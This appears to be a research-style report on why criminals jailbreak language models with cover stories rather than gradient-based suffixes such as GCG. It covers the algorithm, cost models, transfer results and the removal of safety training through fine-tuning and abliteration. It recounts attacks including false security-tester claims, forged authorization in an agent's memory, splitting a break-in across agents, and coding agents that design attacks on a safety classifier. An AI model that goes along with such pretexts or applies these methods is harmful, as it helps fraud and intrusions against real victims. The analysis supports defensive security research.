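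Old human-written prompts circulate in the same places. The security company Bitsight found people still sharing jailbreaks from 2023, including a free one for ChatGPT advertised on a site called DarkForums. These jailbreaks may no longer work, since a forum post can stay up long after its prompt stops working.

### The same stories, told to agents

Attackers have also begun handing whole operations to AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used Claude to run a campaign by falsely claiming to be doing security testing, the same lie that appears in the Talos logs, but on a larger scale.

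An attacker using an agent can lie about authorization once instead of in every session. A Russian-speaking fraudster in the Talos files was building a chatbot to trick people out of money, mainly cryptocurrency. The fraudster wrote into the model's long-term memory that the work was authorized and that all targets were "pre-approved", so every later session began with the false permission in place.

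The makers of Hephaestus, a toolkit that can run an entire break-in without supervision, avoided refusals by dividing the work among more than a dozen agents and describing each job in neutral words. Each agent had a narrow role so that none had the full plan. Talos found little or no sign of objections in the models' responses. The operators broke into several organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

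Agents have made these operations much faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from Google's September 2026 report in which an attacker took thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker had built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that two months later, Google found a server running a system that studied software updates to learn which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not yet installed the updates.

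In these cases, attackers automated the hacking rather than the jailbreaks. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at a much larger scale. This is indirect evidence about jailbreaks, since Hultquist was talking about breaking into companies, not getting past a model's refusals. But it resembles what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers, who also had little reason to invent new methods while the old ones still worked.

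### Who is missing from the records

The evidence comes from people whom somebody managed to observe, and each way of observing them leaves out a different group.

| Kind of record | How investigators got it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shared online | Collected posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks | Prompts that people kept private; whether anyone did harm with them |
| Developers' threat reports | Investigated suspicious accounts and break-ins | Attackers who escaped notice; misuse of models that run elsewhere |
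| Files from attackers' machines | Found them exposed online | Careful attackers; people who don't use AI coding tools |
| Underground advertisements | Read forums where sellers promote their tools | Private sales; whether the product does what the seller claims |

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its examples as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. If anything, this should favor exotic attacks, because a criminal using a computed string against Claude would be more novel than one making the now familiar claim to be a security tester. The Talos files have the opposite bias. People who leave their logs open to the internet are probably less careful than average, and perhaps less likely to try anything technically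 demanding, although some of the operators in those files were highly skilled.

The recorded outcomes also differ. Google's early cases are mostly failures, while Talos describes many attempts that worked. The two groups examined different models and users, and Google works on strengthening Gemini's defenses when it finds a new pretext, so this difference doesn't by itself show that safety declined between 2025 and 2026. Case studies can't establish how often attackers try a technique, and even that count wouldn't measure how well the technique works.

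Much misuse involves no jailbreak. Google finds that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. In 2025 the Russian state hackers APT28 used malware against Ukraine that prompted an open-weight model for commands to gather system information and copy documents. By Google's description, the prompts contained no false identity or claim of permission, and an ordinary administrator might have sent similar ones. Another piece of malware, HONESTCUE, requested code from Gemini with a prompt that Google thinks would be unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

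The scarcity of gradient-based jailbreaks is less surprising if most attackers never meet a refusal. Few attackers would then need a jailbreak at all, and those who do can often get by with saying that the request is for a competition or a client. A stronger method would help only the remaining attackers, who can also switch models.

### Would anyone notice an optimized string?

The Talos analysts reported finding no sophisticated encoding in the logs. Their report doesn't specifically mention adversarial suffixes, but they were reading prompts to find out how attackers got past refusals, so they would very likely have noticed a GCG suffix and remarked on it. The logs are incomplete, however. For one operator, who was harvesting passwords and access keys from vulnerable websites, Talos recovered instruction files and results but no conversation.

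Developers could miss an optimized string more easily than a human-written jailbreak. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as its ways of finding misuse. Any of these might catch an attacker from an account's activity, without anyone examining the wording of the requests. A failed jailbreak also leaves a refusal behind, while one that works immediately may attract no attention. If optimized strings worked immediately, threat reports would underrepresent them.

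A false claim of ownership that works on the first try leaves no refusal behind, just like a suffix that works on the first try. The lie also looks like an ordinary customer's message, which a suffix does not. Undetected successes therefore can't easily explain why investigators keep finding lies rather than suffixes. A company that discovered a working suffix would have good reason not to publish it, but could still report that criminals were using one.

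When an optimized prompt is readable, an investigator who has only the finished text can't tell whether a program found it. The hacker who changed the story after a refusal from Gemini left signs of trial and error that suggest a person was at work, but many of the other examples have no such signs. The records are therefore much stronger evidence against widespread use of gibberish suffixes than against optimization in general.

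The largest gap in the records is models that people run on their own computers, where no developer sees the prompts. Full access to the weights makes GCG easiest to run there, but attackers also have the least need for it there because uncensored models are already available. An attacker could still compute a suffix privately and send it to a commercial model, but the developer could then see it, and the suffix would have to work on a model it was not made for.

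## What each kind of attack costs the attacker

A standard GCG run takes about two hours on a data-center graphics card, which anyone can rent for a few dollars an hour, so computing costs can't explain why criminals avoid gradient-based jailbreaks. But an attacker can lie about owning a server in one sentence, while GCG also requires a model's weights, some technical skill, and a suffix that keeps working long enough to justify the effort. How much this effort matters depends on the attacker's alternatives, one of which is to use a model that doesn't refuse.

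### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG needs a score to optimize. Zou and colleagues score each suffix by how probable it makes an agreeable opening to the reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that starts this way usually goes on to answer. Scoring a particular harmful answer in full would require the attacker to write it in advance, and the suffix would suit only that request. The opening includes the restatement because a suffix could also make "Sure" likely by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

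Let *x* be the request plus the suffix, and let *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ be the tokens of the desired opening. GCG looks for the suffix that makes this number as small as possible:

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) − … − log *p*(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

The sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole opening. *L* is about 13.8 if the model gives the opening a one-in-a-million chance, and about 0.7 if the chance is one in two.

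Attackers can't change tokens by small amounts, as they can with pixels, and trying every suffix is infeasible because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10⁸⁹ suffixes of 20 tokens.

GCG gets around this by representing each position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. Real text only produces 0s and 1s, but the model's equations also work for values in between, so GCG can compute how *L* would change if another token's entry rose slightly above 0. One backward pass through the model gives this derivative for every token at every position, about 600,000 numbers in all.

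These derivatives describe tiny changes, while a real swap takes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The slope under your feet says little about the height of the ground a mile away. GCG therefore uses the derivatives only to make a shortlist, and each step goes like this:

1. Compute the derivatives and list the most promising tokens for each position. With 20 positions and 256 tokens each, this gives 5,120 possible swaps.
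2. Pick 512 of these swaps at random.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes to find its true *L*.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest *L* and start again from there.

Almost all the computation in GCG goes into running the candidates through the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) counts the derivative calculation as equal to three ordinary runs of the model. Even in the paper's reduced version of GCG, which tests 128 candidates per step, the derivative calculation accounts for only about 2% of the search's computation.

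Zou and colleagues improved on AutoPrompt, an older method, by spreading the candidate swaps more widely without testing fewer of them. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG considers all positions at once. In their test on Vicuna, GCG got the model to produce the target text 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

### 256,000 evaluations for 20 tokens

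Nasr and colleagues give the usual settings as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which makes 256,000 evaluations for one 20-token suffix, or 12,800 per token. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a run with default settings takes 1.8 hours on an NVIDIA A100, which is about 40 evaluations a second.

The attacker runs these evaluations on a private copy of a model, not by messaging a chatbot, and each one measures the probability of the opening without writing an answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that GCG uses its full budget of steps without stopping early, and that the suffix with the lowest *L* may still not produce a jailbreak.

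A person in a chat window makes far fewer attempts than GCG. After Gemini refused to help, the hacker whom Google watched needed only a new cover story, which was that they were in a hacking competition. A GCG run takes much longer than making up a story like that, but only slightly longer than the hour and a half or so that a student spent writing the first version of DAN, a famous jailbreak.

Searching for plain-language jailbreaks is cheap even when a program does it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also reports that PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, took 34 seconds on average, used 366 megabytes of ordinary memory and cost about $0.03 in fees. GCG needed 72 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. The comparison gives no dollar figure for GCG, but at an assumed rent of $2 an hour the run would cost $3.60, more than a hundred times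 as much as PAIR. So even an attacker who can program and wants to automate the work has a reason to stay with readable prompts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each attack needed to succeed on half of the test requests. They compared GCG and PAIR with a program that picks at random from eight ready-made templates, including role-play and a fake developer mode. On the seven models where both GCG and the templates reached 50%, GCG needed between 2.4 and 20 times as much computation as the templates did. The gap was smallest on a model with half a billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, GCG needed 20 times as much computation as it had on the smaller model, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

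In this experiment, GCG stopped after 10 steps and 1,280 candidates, 0.5% of the usual number. It never reached 50% on two models, though a full search might have. The experiment is therefore better evidence about quick, low-compute attacks than about what GCG can do in a full search.

The ranking also depends on how resource use is measured. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* uses a score that penalizes extra iterations. This penalty lowers PAIR's score more than GCG's, probably because each PAIR iteration uses more resources. PAP, which has a model rewrite a request persuasively, uses the fewest resources in that comparison and needs only one call per request. It did better than GCG against one small model, Zephyr, and worse against Vicuna.

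### A simple cost model

Suppose an attacker pays a setup cost *F* to create or find a jailbreak and gets *N* successes out of it before it stops working. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average, so

expected cost per success = *F*/*N* + *c*/*p*

The numbers in this table are invented. They include the value of the attacker's time and are based on the generous assumption that a working suffix succeeds twice as often as a human-written jailbreak.

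| Attacker | *F* | *N* | *c* | *p* | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a cover story | $5 | 10 | $0.50 | 0.25 | $2.50 |
| Copies a prompt from a forum | $0 | 10 | $0.50 | 0.25 | $2.00 |
| Computes a suffix that soon stops working | $200 | 10 | $0.50 | 0.50 | $21.00 |
| Computes a suffix that lasts | $200 | 10,000 | $0.50 | 0.50 | $1.02 |
| Copies a suffix that still works | $0 | 10 | $0.50 | 0.50 | $1.00 |

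With these numbers, computing a suffix becomes cheaper than writing cover stories once the suffix has worked 134 times. Most of the $200 pays for a programmer's time, so cheaper graphics cards would barely change that number.

Copying a working suffix is the cheapest option in the table because somebody else has already paid the $200. Zou and colleagues designed GCG to find universal suffixes, which work on many requests, so a good one could in principle be used thousands of times. The argument that GCG is too expensive is therefore strong if filters or updates quickly block suffixes, but it fails if suffixes keep working and transfer to the models attackers want to use.

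Attackers also have to replace prompts that get blocked. The human-written prompts that OpenAI blocked in November 2023 usually worked again after a little rewording, but a blocked suffix may need a new search, so the attacker could have to spend much of *F* again.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't. Someone arguing with a chatbot learns from each refusal, so *p* rises as the conversation goes on and *c*/*p* overstates the cost of a human-written jailbreak. The formula understates the cost for someone who keeps pasting in a prompt that the developer has already blocked, because they learn nothing and may never succeed.

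### People with the weights rarely need a jailbreak

The model above leaves out access. GCG needs derivatives, which the companies that run closed models don't provide, so an attacker who wants to use it on a closed chatbot has to compute the suffix on a different model and hope that it carries over. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes a more restrictive case in network security, where the detectors aren't built for outsiders to query at all.

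Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its gradients and use them to search for an adversarial suffix. But they can also change the model so that it stops refusing, and then no later request needs a suffix.

One way to remove a model's safety training is to train it further. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another team needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had refused. A newer method, abliteration, requires no training. The attacker finds a direction in the model's internal activations linked to refusal, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent it.

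These changes make models comply with most unsafe requests, but not all. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used different models and requests and found rates of 69% for modified models and 23% for unmodified ones.

Until late 2025, abliteration took some knowledge of how language models work inside. Then a programmer released Heretic, a free tool that does it with a single command. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the number of new uncensored models published each month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, rose from about 89 before Heretic's release to about 338 after it. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

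Most users don't need Heretic either, because they can download a model that someone else has already modified. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, many small enough for an ordinary computer. If Hugging Face removes one, copies usually remain under other accounts. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* shows that an attacker may not even need a computer that can run a model. Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS and its partner Censys found 175,108 machines whose owners had left their models open to the internet, where a stranger could use them for free. At least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its guardrails.

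The number of criminals who use such models is much harder to estimate. 10a Labs counted repositories, not people, and used a language model to classify them without checking its accuracy against human judgments. The classifier labeled 411 of 1,643 applications built on uncensored models, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group of applications. Lin and colleagues' list of models includes Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model that never had much safety training. It had more than 19 million downloads, but most of the people who downloaded it probably planned to use it harmlessly. Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found only 32 listings that involved uncensored models.

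Those listings do show people using uncensored models where they might otherwise have used a jailbreak. Twenty of them advertised applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to paid criminal chatbots, and one shared a script for it. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes an even more direct example, in which a cybercrime forum user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls and another user recommended Heretic. The Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos files also switched to an uncensored model after failing to persuade the first model.

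An uncensored model is a weaker substitute when the attacker needs the best model available. The International AI Safety Report, which WYSU cites, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gap hardly matters for writing scam messages, but it could matter a lot for finding new software flaws. Some attackers can divide the work between models. Sokhansanj cites a team that showed how to write basic malware with an uncensored model and then improve it with a more capable model whose safeguards were intact.

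The attackers who most need a jailbreak are those who want to use a leading closed model, and they can't get the gradients that a gradient-based attack needs from it. Human-written jailbreaks don't need gradients and work through the same chat window as any other request.

### Skill, time and lost accounts

Running GCG takes some programming and a working knowledge of language models, while copying a prompt takes neither. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied how much effort ordinary cybercriminals put into AI, using 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that might concern AI, about 3,200 of which were read closely. It found that low-skill users got little out of AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts. Most people who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than tools built for crime.

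Hughes and colleagues also argue that the cybercrime underground rarely invents new technical attacks because it lacks the money and skills for research. Instead, it adapts what universities, companies and governments have developed. Criminals could still adapt GCG, since Zou and colleagues published their code in 2023. The argument suggests that they would adopt gradient-based jailbreaks once somebody turned them into an easy-to-use product, as Heretic did for removing refusals.

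The study deliberately leaves out government hackers and serious organized crime. Government hackers could find someone to run GCG, so lack of skill can't explain why the ones in Google's reports instead told Gemini that they were students or security testers. This easier method sometimes worked, so even a little extra effort would have been a reason not to use GCG.

Attackers who use a company's model also risk losing their accounts. SentinelLABS notes that the leading providers have security and fraud teams, limit how fast customers can send requests, and cut off abusers. In the cost model, if each attempt has a probability *r* of losing an account worth *A*, the cost per attempt rises from *c* to *c* + *rA*. With an invented 2% risk and a $50 account, each attempt costs an extra $1, which adds $4 to the cost of each success at a success rate of 0.25.

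This risk is sometimes higher for human-written jailbreaks. Someone who tries out cover stories on a live service puts the account at risk with every refusal, whereas GCG's 256,000 evaluations run on the attacker's own machine, where no company can see them. A suffix that worked the first time could therefore be safer. The risk is much higher for optimization attacks that query the closed model directly, because thousands of similar forbidden requests are easy to notice. Stolen accounts lower *A* for everyone, and attackers who run the model on their own computer avoid the risk completely.

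### Has AI made optimization cheap?

An attacker in 2026 doesn't need to understand GCG to run it. The code is public, and a coding assistant can install it, fix errors and adjust the settings. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents designing better attacks. Researchers gave the agents 33 existing methods, a program for scoring new ones, and access to graphics cards. The agents wrote an attack, tested it, studied the result and tried again.

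One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI built to judge whether messages are safe. The best existing method got 48% of 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the model, while the best method written by Claude got 80% past it. The Claude agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only GCG.

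This is a serious objection to the claim that gradient-based jailbreaks are rare because they require skill, and it makes that explanation weaker now than it was in 2023. In the invented example, if AI help cuts the cost of making a suffix from $200 to $20, computing one becomes cheaper than writing cover stories after 14 successes instead of 134.

AI help has reduced some of the attacker's requirements much more than others. In the test against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, *Claudini* allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' rule of two operations per parameter per token, a standard GCG run on a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷. The AI agents therefore found better uses for roughly the same amount of computing. Their methods still need the target's derivatives. *Claudini* gives this as one reason to expect little dangerous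 misuse, and the other is that the new attacks aren't a large jump in strength.

AI can also make readable jailbreaks easier to produce. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a whole program for generating jailbreaks, including its templates. Three judge models score the results, and the agent keeps a change only if the score improves. This loop needs the target's answers but not its gradients, so it can run against closed models. An attacker with a good coding agent may therefore have even less reason to learn about gradients.

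*Claudini*'s choice of target does suggest one case where gradient-based attacks could be worth the effort. A company might use an open-weight safety model to check messages before they reach its chatbot. An attacker could download the same model and compute the derivatives a gradient-based attack needs. Removing the refusals from that copy instead would not change the one the company runs. The attacker would still have to know which safety model the company uses and get the chatbot to comply with the request.

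Skill was probably not the main obstacle to gradient-based jailbreaks. If it had been, these attacks should have started to appear in attackers' logs as coding agents improved. The operators in the Talos files already had coding agents on their machines, and they used them to build attack software and send spam, telling the agents that the work was authorized.

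## Whether an attack carries over to other models and requests

An adversarial suffix is easy to copy, but the copy is useful only if it works on the new user's model and request. A suffix computed on one model transfers across models if it also works on another. A suffix computed for one forbidden question transfers across requests, or is universal, if it also gets answers to many others.

Anyone using gradients against a closed chatbot needs an attack that carries over from another model, because they can't compute the chatbot's own gradients. Carrying over to other requests is less essential, but it lets an attacker use the result of one search to get many answers.

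### The 2023 figures

Zou and colleagues tried to get both kinds of transfer by running GCG on 25 requests and two sizes of the Vicuna chatbot at once, choosing the token swaps that worked best overall. They did this twice, then a third time with two sizes of another open chatbot, Guanaco, added to the mix. They tried the three suffixes on 388 new requests and got these success rates on commercial models:

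| Model | Request alone | Request with "Sure, here's" | Best single suffix | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes worked alone or if all three worked when joined together. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 are generous because the researchers collected eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them complied.

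Trying more suffixes raised the success rate a lot on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on Claude 2, where requests that failed with one suffix mostly failed with the others too. Joining the three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the message and replied with a question about what it meant. In one run, transfer to other models improved for the first half of the search and then got worse, apparently because GCG had begun to overfit the suffix to the models used in the search.

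### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) reported a much weaker result in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They call a suffix a "trigger" and use "universal" to mean that it works on every model, not on every request. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title but the same main finding. The researchers computed new suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, then tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the request alone.

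The suffixes carried over to a few models but had almost no effect on six others, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families. Developers had trained these six for safety using comparisons between better and worse answers, whereas Vicuna had been trained only to imitate example answers.

Computing suffixes directly on the six resistant models didn't help much. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Often the suffixes had little effect even on the model they were computed for. On the larger Llama 2, its own suffixes raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three had no effect.

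These searches ran for about 1,730 steps on average, so they might have overfit in the way Zou and colleagues noticed. But Meade and colleagues also repeated the original procedure with 500 steps. Their results were similar to the 2023 paper's on four open models both teams had tested, and they still saw no transfer to Llama 2. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. The 2023 result could therefore be reproduced, but it doesn't extend to many other models.

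GPT-3.5 is an exception, even though OpenAI had trained it on human preferences too. This may be because Vicuna resembles ChatGPT, as Zou and colleagues suspected. If so, an attacker could train a model to imitate any closed chatbot and compute suffixes on that model.

Another experiment by Meade and colleagues makes this plan look less promising. They made a copy of Llama 2's chat model by training another model on its answers. The copy refused dangerous requests almost as reliably as the original, but after 100 steps of GCG, suffixes had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the copy and not at all on the original. The copy had learned to refuse but not to resist suffixes, so a suffix's success on a copy may be little evidence that it will work on the original.

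Learning from comparisons may not be the reason the six models were resistant. A much smaller model that Meade and colleagues trained this way was as easy to attack as one that had only imitated examples. The amount of training data or the size of the model may also matter.

Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed GCG's score so that the search concentrates on the format of a compliant answer, such as numbered steps, instead of its subject. One of their suffixes, computed from a single question, worked on 96% of other questions. They report that their suffixes also transfer to new models better than GCG's do. Some of GCG's poor transfer may therefore come from its particular score rather than from optimization in general.

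Matt Fredrikson, who helped invent GCG and now runs the AI security company Gray Swan, discussed transfer in CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The program description mentions jailbreaks "found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems", without specifying whether these were suffixes or readable prompts. Fredrikson was probably recalling GCG, because the wording fits the 2023 experiments well and the description then covers Gray Swan's newer work of training AI attackers. That is a guess, and the description is not good evidence that suffixes computed on small models still break the leading ones in 2026.

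### Why some suffixes work on more requests

Two studies from 2025 looked inside models to find out what distinguishes a suffix that works widely from one that doesn't.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) computed 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma 2 model, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers also made 100 suffixes each for a Qwen 2.5 and a Llama 3.1 model.

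The suffixes act mainly on a few marker tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. A model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these markers, nearly all successful jailbreaks failed. When they copied the attention results at the markers from a successful prompt into a failed one, the jailbreak worked in most cases.

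They then measured how much of the information arriving at the last marker came from the suffix. Let *y* be the vector that attention adds at that marker, and let *y*ₛ be the part of *y* that comes from the suffix. The suffix's share is

(*y*ₛ · *y*) / (*y* · *y*)

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had about one and a half times the share of other text in the same position, including a handwritten jailbreak, and left almost none for the request itself. Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the model layer the researchers focused on.

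Rewarding a large share during the search raised the average suffix's success across requests from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak instead of meaningless characters mostly gave similar gains, so an attacker can get a better suffix by combining the two approaches. But these results only cover transfer across requests within a single model.

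Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied both kinds of transfer. They computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models, which makes 10,000 suffixes per model. Their explanation relies on the refusal direction *v*, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. If *a* is the activation for a bare request and *a*ₛ is the activation once the suffix is added, the suffix's push away from refusal is

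push = *a* · *v* − *a*ₛ · *v*

On all four models, suffixes with a stronger push tended to transfer better across requests. With the other measured factors at their averages, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. The similarity between two requests made little difference, so a suffix made for a question about weapons could work about as well on a question about fraud as on another about weapons.

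Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse, even though Llama 3.2 was the harder of the two to jailbreak. This is only one pair of small models, but the result is unfavorable for attackers, who usually need to transfer suffixes from an easier model to a harder one. They can compute gradients on open-weight models, which Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

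### Do human-written jailbreaks carry over better?

If suffixes transfer badly, better transfer might explain why attackers prefer prose. The argument would go like this:

1. Language models learn from similar text, and their developers train them all to be helpful.
2. They therefore share habits, such as staying in character or trusting someone who sounds like a professional.
3. Human-written jailbreaks exploit these shared habits, while suffixes exploit the quirks of one model.
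4. Human-written jailbreaks therefore carry over better.

The first two steps are plausible. Zico Kolter, another of GCG's inventors, said in *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that AI systems "can be tricked in ways people can be tricked". He also said that some things fool models but would never fool a person, so some habits that models share are not human ones.

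Shared habits don't guarantee that an attack will transfer, though, because developers can train against them or add filters. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, social engineering and pressure mattered most, while scrambled characters and other obfuscation added little. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI didn't test attacks that adapt to each refusal, so a patient person might still be able to jailbreak those two models.

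FAR.AI's tests also offer some evidence about whether jailbreaks carry over to other requests. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced detailed answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm. The Cognitive Revolution reports that a few worked in as many as four areas, and that attacks guided by experts carried over between areas better than other attacks.

The third step is the weakest. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes pushed all four of their models away from refusal, so suffixes exploit something the models have in common, even if each model represents it differently. Some suffixes also contain meaningful text. Zou and colleagues found one with a nearly readable instruction to repeat the request and begin agreeably, and they had the impression that such text was more common when they searched on several models at once.

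Readable prompts can also fail to transfer. Meade and colleagues also tested the version of AutoDAN that evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm. Its prompts transferred inconsistently, and especially badly to the six resistant models. The algorithm had selected them for their effect on Vicuna, which may have made them specific to Vicuna despite their fluent wording. People don't select words this way when they write a cover story, so this result doesn't show that human-written jailbreaks transfer badly.

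A fair test of the conclusion would take human-written jailbreaks and suffixes that work equally well on one set of models, then try both unchanged on another set. Zou and colleagues' table falls well short of this, because its only human-written prompt is "Sure, here's". Shen and colleagues' figures can't be compared with those in the table, even though their best prompts look better than any suffix there, because GPT-3.5 without any jailbreak answered far more of Shen and colleagues' questions than of Zou and colleagues' requests.

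In the cost experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the same templates worked on at least seven open models, while GCG computed new suffixes for each. This shows that some readable prompts carry over widely among open models, but not that they carry over better than suffixes, because nobody in that experiment tested a suffix from one model on another.

### New versions of the same model

An updated chatbot is in effect a different model, and human-written jailbreaks can stop working on it, as most of the well-known ones did when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, but that the time this took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Its testers look for jailbreaks that they can reuse across many harmful requests. They wouldn't have needed seven hours to find another if their old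 ones had still worked on the new models.

Gray Swan, which also sells defenses against such attacks, tests 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with attacks drawn from public competitions. In November 2026, it reported a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons in a single attempt from Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At 1.4%, an attacker would need about 71 independent attempts on average. If the tracker reuses old competition prompts unchanged, these low rates partly reflect how quickly prompts stop working. If someone updates the prompts for each model, the rates are a better measure of how strong the new defenses are.

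Suffixes also become less effective over time. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their results before publishing and expected the examples in their paper to stop working. But blocking particular strings doesn't block the method for finding them, and Meade and colleagues could still compute new suffixes that transferred to GPT-3.5. These scattered results don't establish whether a typical suffix lasts longer than a typical human-written jailbreak.

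### Working on the target itself

Human-written jailbreaks would have an advantage even if they transferred no better than GCG suffixes, because their writers can test them directly on the target model. Someone using GCG against a closed model has to rely on transfer, which is the least dependable part of the attack.

Transfer matters to people who write jailbreaks by hand mainly when they reuse an old prompt or move to a new model. If the prompt fails, they can change it and try again in the same chat window. They also may not need a single jailbreak that works for every request, since they can invent a new excuse each time.

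Like human attackers, PAIR works directly on the target model, using another model to write the jailbreaks. The need for transfer therefore helps explain why attackers avoid gradients, but not why they write jailbreaks themselves.

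## Why readable requests get past safety training and filters

A company can try to stop a jailbreak by training the model to refuse or by filtering the message before the model answers. Plain language has an advantage against both defenses, because developers train models to do what people ask in ordinary prose, and a polite lie contains none of the strange text that some filters look for.

### Helpfulness against refusal

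Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, an explanation researchers still use. One is competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, in which the model has learned to do something its safety training never covered.

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can make them. In prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. It then has to continue from that opening. Hardly any text on the internet follows an enthusiastic agreement with a refusal, so the most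 probable continuation is the forbidden answer.

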